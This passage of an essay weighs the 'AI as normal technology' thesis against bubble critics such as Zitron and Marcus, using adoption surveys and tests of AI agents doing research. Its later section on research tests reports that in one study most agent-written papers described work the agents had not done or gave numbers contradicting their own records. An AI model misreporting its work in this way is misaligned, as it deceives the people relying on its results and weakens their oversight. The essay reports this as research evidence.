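Anthropic has since had to give investors a prospectus with audited accounts, and it could be prosecuted and sued if the revenue figure in it were false. This makes fraud on the scale Zitron suggests much less likely at Anthropic. OpenAI has not yet had to provide such a prospectus.

### Zitron's forecasts

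In 2026, Luu reviewed Zitron's predictions. He asked ChatGPT for a list of them, without asking for good or bad ones, and read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He threw out predictions that were untestable or bound to come true, and scored only those whose outcome was known. He found Zitron wrong on "roughly everything" and thought the reasoning was as bad as the results.

Luu's detailed example is a November 2024 talk in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Meta, Google and Microsoft were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue then rose from $165 billion in 2024 to $201 billion in 2025, and revenue at the other two also grew by at least 15%. Zitron had relied on an outside estimate of Facebook's traffic that showed the opposite trend to Meta's own figures. Separately, he said that Google should have fired its chief executive for forecasting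 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot, which went on to reach 750 million.

Luu's review is limited because he alone chose and scored the predictions, he was openly exasperated with Zitron, and he expects that his post contains errors. But he was fair to Zitron on at least one point. Other critics had counted OpenAI's survival as a failed prediction, and Luu pointed out that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, which it then raised. Luu didn't score this prediction because a company that loses money has almost no other options.

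Zitron does not appear to have answered Luu or The Argument directly. When Vanity Fair asked about his wrong predictions, he said he had learned a lot in the two years since 2024. He had earlier written that attaching dates to predictions "isn't super useful" and that he would rather describe what the bubble bursting would involve. Greenspan's early warning about the dot-com boom suggests that this approach makes some sense. But Luu found that after November 2025 most of Zitron's forecasts were either untestable or not yet due, so the change also made him harder to prove wrong.

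The Argument's main complaint is that Zitron has changed his case. In 2024 he quoted companies that said AI had no effect on their business, and argued that the models would have to improve a great deal before they could make money. That was reasonable, but the models then improved and companies started paying for them, and he has since relied more and more on accusations of fraud. He also counts both the size of the data-centre programme and the delays to it against AI, although delays would reduce any glut.

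Zitron's record is a good reason not to rely on him, but it doesn't rule out a bubble. The Argument sketches a better case for one, in which people pay for AI because it is useful but the market may be too small. Programming is the main use so far. The United States had about 1.9 million software workers in 2024, and the median salary for engineers was around $130,000, which implies a total wage bill of roughly $250 billion. If AI companies could collect the equivalent of a fifth of that, they would have $50 billion a year. Sales to programmers in other countries would add to this, but the planned spending makes sense only if AI also sells well outside programming.

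### How many people use AI, and how much

Narayanan and Kapoor's original evidence for slow diffusion was a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI. According to Narayanan's World Bank slides, this use amounted to only 0.5–3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. These figures imply that AI makes each hour in which it is used about a quarter more productive, and that the total gain is small because so few hours involve AI.

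The published version of the research, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, has somewhat higher figures for late 2024. It reports that 45% of people aged 18 to 64 used generative AI and that it assisted between 1% and 7% of working hours. Among workers, 27% had used it for work in the previous week and 10% every workday.

Use has grown since then. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* estimates that 62% of Americans used generative AI at work or at home in May 2026. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 16% of employees used AI at work daily in the third quarter. The share was 53% when it included everyone who used AI at work at least a few times a year.

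Companies show a similar gap. A quarter of American businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same as before. That is higher than the Census Bureau's figure for AI use, but the Census Bureau covers businesses of every size, most of them small, whereas McKinsey's respondents tend to work for larger ones. McKinsey's figure also includes companies that reported only a tiny effect.

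The normal technology thesis predicts this pattern. People can try a chatbot in a minute, but companies take years to reorganise around one, so occasional use should run well ahead of daily use and of profit. The pattern would look the same for a while if most people had tried the technology and found it only slightly useful. The trend helps to distinguish the two explanations. Daily use at work has risen from about 10% to 16% in under two years, if the two surveys are comparable. That growth is slow, but one would expect use of a fad to decline.

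### The argument over speed

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* argues that people are taking up AI faster than most technologies in history, and notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years sooner than Instagram and Netflix. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the survey that Narayanan and Kapoor used as evidence of shallow use, also found that AI had spread faster than the personal computer or the internet, counting from each technology's first mass-market product.

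Narayanan and Kapoor reply that what matters is how long people use AI and what they use it for. For example, almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. They also object to comparing how quickly ChatGPT, Instagram and Netflix reached 100 million users. Instagram is of little use until a user's friends join, and Netflix started with a small catalogue and a subscription fee, whereas anyone curious could try ChatGPT at once. They say ChatGPT then took another year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million.

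Narayanan and Kapoor are right that two months of sign-ups are weak evidence of how people work, but later events have weakened some of their own evidence. OpenAI was approaching a billion weekly users by spring 2026, so the slowdown after the first rush did not last. The low use of thinking models is also weaker evidence of slow adoption than it seems. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model for the user, so some of the low use was due to a clumsy product, which a company can fix quickly, and had little to do with slow-changing habits.

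Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and writes the newsletter How to Think About Technology, finds the adoption of generative AI ordinary, "boring even". In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a talk he gave to historians in November 2026, he described adoption as people learning from one another. Hype leads some people to experiment. Early adopters show colleagues what is possible, and the colleagues try the tool and keep using it if it works for them. Most people wait until a tool is plainly useful and easy to learn. Vinsel is not sceptical of the tools themselves and says historians now know AI is useful for their research.

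His account explains why a survey taken during a boom can mislead. Hype leads more people to try AI, and some of them will stop. Some workers use it because their managers insist, and he says the manager is the real adopter in those cases. But he gives no figures for speed, and this learning from one another could take three years or thirty. He also cites research by Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch showing that not every new technology comes with a bubble, so a crash need not follow even if AI is adopted like other technologies.

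### Why shallow use worries investors

If daily use at work kept rising by about three percentage points a year, half of American employees would be daily users in roughly ten years. This is only a rough guide, because adoption is seldom linear and often speeds up in the middle. Ten years would be quick compared with the adoption of electricity, but long enough to go through two generations of chips that each last five years.

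Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said AI investment could threaten financial stability if profits arrive late, expectations prove inflated or the public loses trust, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor see a delay of several years as a normal part of how technology spreads, but a company that has borrowed to buy chips has to pay interest throughout the delay.

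Shallow use across the economy is compatible with the revenue growth that impressed Thompson, because a small group of customers, most obviously programmers, can spend a great deal. Thompson and Kedrosky discussed whether the boom in agents might be a "sugar high", with growth slowing sharply once most software engineers have them. AI companies would then have to find growth among businesses that have barely started to use AI and those that use it but have yet to see any effect on profit.

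## What capability tests show, and what each side would do

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 to widespread disappointment, which Marcus took as support for what he had been saying for years. Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘It’s almost tragic’*, quotes him calling the model "underwhelming", though not bad, and saying that OpenAI had basically sold it as AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, said in September that readers who found their thesis more convincing because of GPT-5 might not have understood it. The thesis is about how long people take to put a technology to use, so it doesn't depend on the technology itself slowing down.

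A few weeks later on Capitalisn't, after Narayanan had left, Zingales drew the conclusion they had warned against. He said that AI might well be a normal technology, because GPT-5 had been a smaller leap than people expected and language models might be reaching diminishing returns. Anyone who accepted the thesis for those reasons would have had to drop it within a year.

### Are the models near their limits?

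Marcus's argument is about how language models work. They are built with deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units to pick up statistical patterns in data. Developers found that the networks made fewer errors as they grew and took in more data, and many hoped that continuing to add size and data, known as scaling, would eventually produce general intelligence. Marcus thinks picking up patterns is different from understanding what they describe. On this view, a bigger network gets better at answering familiar kinds of question but still can't reason reliably about unfamiliar ones. In 2012 he compared deep learning to a ladder that would not reach the moon, and in 2022 he wrote that it was "hitting a wall". He favours hybrid systems that combine networks with explicit symbols and rules, like those of algebra or an ordinary computer program.

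He also argues that so many people disagree with him because they tend to see a mind in anything that behaves a little like a person, an error he calls the "gullibility gap". He told Lichtenberg that the whole AI market depended on people not understanding that the machines "don't actually work like you".

In a November 2025 conversation with Bateman, Zitron said that developers were running out of high-quality training data and that scaling had hit its limits. Even if he was right about the data, developers could still improve their models by training them through trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, and by letting them work longer on each problem.

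Results from 2026 show that Zitron was wrong. AI has helped to solve some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was proved in November. AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks with many steps, now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. In an earlier experiment by Kapoor and his colleagues, an agent built and released an iPhone app without human help.

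Marcus's case has held up better than Zitron's, but not well. He said that scaling alone would not produce AGI, and a machine that proves theorems may still lack the breadth of human intelligence. He could also point out that researchers checked several of the new proofs with Lean, a program that verifies every step by fixed logical rules. A language model paired with such a checker is close to the hybrid he recommends. But a checker only rejects bad steps, and in many cases the good ideas came from the model. His 2022 claim that deep learning was hitting a wall is hard to reconcile with the proofs it helped produce in 2026.

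Narayanan's own technical predictions also look worse than they did. In October 2025 McLean asked him on Capitalisn't whether language models could ever make leaps like Newton's and Einstein's. He said that he didn't know, but that current models lacked "whatever that spark is" and that getting it would probably take a different kind of product. He doubted that companies selling chatbots to billions of users would build it, because creativity involves exploring a lot of random paths, and people don't want that in an assistant that does their shopping. He also made an argument very close to Marcus's, that human-like AI was many breakthroughs away because the performance of AI systems could collapse when the inputs were slightly unfamiliar.

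Several chatbot companies have since produced major mathematical results. Narayanan can still defend part of what he said. His example of a great scientific leap was the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun, which required someone to reject what everyone believed and persuade other scientists to take the idea seriously. A mathematician who proves a famous conjecture answers a question that others already consider important. Still, his claim that "we have a lot of time" on the technical side was much easier to believe in 2025. He was right to tell his hosts at once that this was not his main point, because the thesis is stronger without it.

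### Research without an answer key

A proof is hard to find but comparatively easy to check. Much other work has no such test, and Narayanan and Kapoor have tried to measure how well agents do it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment from a project called CRUX. The team approached the researchers behind two unpublished papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model that analyses tables has changed in character. The researchers wrote out each paper's main research question without hinting at promising approaches, and an agent then tried to answer it and write its own paper.

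The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, separate funds for experiments, and access to the open web. Since the human papers were not public, it could not look up or remember their findings. The original authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

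The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled those the human authors had started with. But they tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data, gave up on the most ambitious ones within about ten hours, and wrote papers about what had not worked. In the persona experiment, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on tables, objected that a few failed attempts did not justify its conclusion that no method of that kind could work.

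The agents also had AI reviewers, who made many of the same criticisms that the human experts made later. Most of the AI reviews were negative. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed a new approach. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and also that the core team is known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. As a precaution, they repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, although this agent had the opposite problem with money, spending its $3,000 in just over two days. They also asked their collaborators for predictions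 beforehand. Nine of the eleven who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors they could not fix. This did not happen, so even this group had underestimated the agents' engineering ability.

The experiment did not test whether human researchers could answer the same questions in six days, and the original authors had spent months on their own work. It shows that the agents could not produce good research in a week, but not that a person could have. The models tested are also no longer the best. The team could not test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research.

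Later tests are consistent with the result, with the important exception that agents in one of them often misreported their work. In *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) had nine agents each write 15 follow-up papers on directions proposed by scientists at American national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agents had not done or gave numbers that contradicted their own records. In CRUX, by contrast, the agents reported their failures honestly.

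The exception is REE, a set of 100 research problems in which an agent has up to 12 hours to improve a working solution and is scored on how well it does. *REE* (Xuan, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 beat an established expert solution on 86% of the problems and GPT-6.1 Sol on 81%. On average, they overtook the expert solutions within two hours.

Agents may do well wherever a score shows whether they are improving, which would reconcile these findings. Kapoor and colleagues take this view and write of a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. But Epoch AI's test doesn't fully fit this explanation. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents could measure performance here too, but their best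 attempts achieved only 15% of the human technique's gains. The agents in REE won mostly by adapting or combining existing methods from their fields. So agents may struggle as much when a task requires a new idea as when it lacks a score. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger study with a similar result, in which hundreds of agents shared papers for twelve weeks and were better at catching errors than at having new ideas.

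None of this shows that the chasm is growing. To show that, researchers would have to repeat the open-ended tests on successive models, as Kapoor and his colleagues plan to do.

### What this means for self-improvement

The CRUX result matters to the normal technology thesis because recursive self-improvement is the development its authors say could upset it. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that agents may speed up narrow tasks, such as making models cheaper to run, without setting off explosive progress. It relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits how much faster the whole can go.

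Suppose AI does half the work of AI research a hundred times faster, and the other half takes as long as before. Research then goes about twice as fast. If AI speeds up 90% of the work that much, research goes about nine times as fast. The authors write that a hundredfold speed-up in some parts would make little difference overall, but this is true only if the slow part is large. Nobody has measured how large it is. Open-ended research could be a big share of it, though the authors admit they don't know whether companies need agents to do such research to build much better models.

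### What each side would do

In his conference keynote in July 2026, Narayanan told an audience of AI researchers that AI was transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution, and added, "We're not AI skeptics." He expects jobs to change radically but does not think any laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. He advised his listeners to build skills that complement AI, such as judgment and taste, whereas some people in Silicon Valley are trying to get rich before their skills lose their value. He also warned that if researchers let AI take over their work without setting boundaries, the political backlash against AI would get worse.

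The November essay extends this from individuals to institutions. Kapoor and colleagues place opinions about AI on a chart with two axes. The vertical axis is how seriously somebody takes AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis is how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable model and its effects, such as regulation, professional norms and the slowness of organisations. The top left contains people who expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. These include many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics, who think the main way to keep people safe is to slow the technology down. The bottom right contains people who want to fit AI into existing institutions and protect them from disruption. Kapoor and colleagues put themselves at the top right, where they think too few people are working.

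Their example is medicine. Someone at the top left might say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and someone at the bottom right that clinical trials will still take years. The authors agree about the trials but ask whether trials have to take so long and whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing, which is what they mean by institutional reform.

They also want more resilience, meaning the ability to cope with harms that nobody foresaw. This makes sense because even someone who forecasts the technology well can fail to foresee its effects on society. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, predicted how AI would develop over the next five years. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor found his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but those about its effects on society mostly wrong, as he himself conceded.

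The chart has no obvious place for the bubble camp, because neither axis is about money. Zitron would probably go at the bottom left, because he sees little potential in the technology and attributes weak corporate demand to a bad product, not to slow organisations. Kedrosky could go at the top right with Narayanan and still expect a crash.

Zitron's remedy is mostly to expose AI companies' finances. He told Bateman that, according to documents he had seen, OpenAI spent $12.4 billion answering users' requests between the start of 2024 and September 2025. He estimated OpenAI's revenue from the share it pays to Microsoft, and put the spending at two or three times that revenue. Such reporting is useful when a company does not publish accounts, whatever one thinks of his forecasts. But it offers little guidance to a school or hospital deciding whether to use a chatbot.

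Marcus wants regulation and different research. In May 2023 he told a US Senate hearing that AI products should go through a safety review, like the one for new drugs, before companies release them widely. Narayanan also wants rules, but he would rather apply them to particular uses, and he relies a good deal on existing ones. In the United States, for example, any medical device needs approval, whether or not it contains AI. Marcus's approach would catch dangers that a general-purpose model poses in every setting, but it could also hold up a harmless use because of a harmful one, which Narayanan's approach avoids.

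A crash would settle Zitron's argument and might free some money for the research that Marcus prefers. It would change Narayanan and Kapoor's programme much less, since people would still have the existing models and still have to decide what to do with them.

### Refusal and friction

The education writer Audrey Watters objects that calling AI "normal" already settles one of those decisions. In her November 2026 talk, she said that the word puts AI in a familiar story in which technology always moves forward and people have to adapt. She cited the historian David Noble, who argued that engineers who present themselves as servants of progress really serve the companies and governments that fund them. She said that AI's promoters are wrong to tell people they have no choice.

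Watters (2026) made the practical side of this argument a month earlier in *Present Company Excepted*. She dismissed as speculation the common claim that generative AI is "here to stay", because technologies disappear for cultural, financial and political reasons as well as technical ones. Some American school districts have already banned generative AI or suspended its use. In *Automating Mistrust*, another post in her newsletter Second Breakfast, she wrote that people who call a technology inevitable are asking others to give up any say over it.

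Narayanan and Kapoor had answered part of this in 2025. They wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, and that they had added "normal" to oppose the idea that AI is an exception to everything people know about technology. Like Watters, they reject the belief that technology determines what happens to society. She is wrong that they consider AI mundane, and they have repeatedly denied it. A school ban is a decision about deployment, which is where they say people should act.

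Even so, they are more comfortable with refusing a particular use than with refusing the technology. In the November essay, Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who make preserving the status quo "a goal unto itself", and give resistance to self-driving cars as an example. The essay offers little support for keeping generative AI out of schools permanently.

Other critics dislike the word for nearly the opposite reason. Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* quotes the computer scientist Ben Recht, who thinks "snake oil" and "normal technology" are both ridiculous extremes that miss how weird computing is.

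The hosts of Capitalisn't worried that Narayanan's argument could be used to attack regulation. Zingales said that if AI is good and regulation slows it down, people who want AGI as fast as possible will conclude that the regulation should go. He mentioned people who want a small state where medical devices need no approval and doctors have no liability. Narayanan answered that his book called for more regulation in many cases and could help people resist deregulation. He argued that no utopia would arrive in the next few years, so a country that removed its protections would suffer the harm without getting the promised benefits.

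That is a fair answer to someone who expects too much too soon, but it works less well against someone who thinks the gains would come quickly once the rules were gone. Narayanan and his colleagues also now want to remove some of the friction themselves, for instance in drug testing, which complicates the answer. They therefore need a way to tell useful obstacles from useless ones. Drug trials show how hard that is, since they are slow partly because they protect patients.

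McLean worried instead that AI was "creeping in through the back door", in ways too small for any institution to stop and consider. Narayanan countered with a survey that found two-thirds of doctors used AI, most of them for tasks such as transcribing notes, which he thought quite sensible. But he had also given an example that supported McLean's view. Students began using chatbots almost overnight, he said, and teachers had a few months to rethink their tests and curricula. No school had decided to deploy the chatbots. Institutions can control the pace of adoption when they buy the technology, but often not when people can open it on their phones.

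### Karpf's middle position

David Karpf, who studies media and politics at George Washington University, agrees with parts of both camps. In *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, Karpf (2026) still counts himself a sceptic, but he sees no point in telling programmers their tools are useless when many he considers smart and decent find them valuable. He thinks AI is real but the AI future is "vaporware", the industry's word for a product that a company announces but never delivers.

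Riley (2026), in *Back to the Futurity*, interviewed Karpf in November about his book on Silicon Valley's predictions. Karpf said that when he finished the main manuscript in January, AI's effect on programming was only just becoming visible, and that by the time of the interview mathematicians were impressed too. He wanted to be humble about how often AI had surprised him. He was as sure as Zitron that the finances did not add up, and he compared AI to the broadband glut of the dot-com years. He expects people to chat with Google, or whatever replaces it, instead of searching.

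Karpf's case for a crash does not require the models to stop improving, so he avoids Zitron's mistake. He is less careful about the long run. He told Riley that the industry's stories about the future are "still obviously false", even though the technology had surprised him twice in a year.
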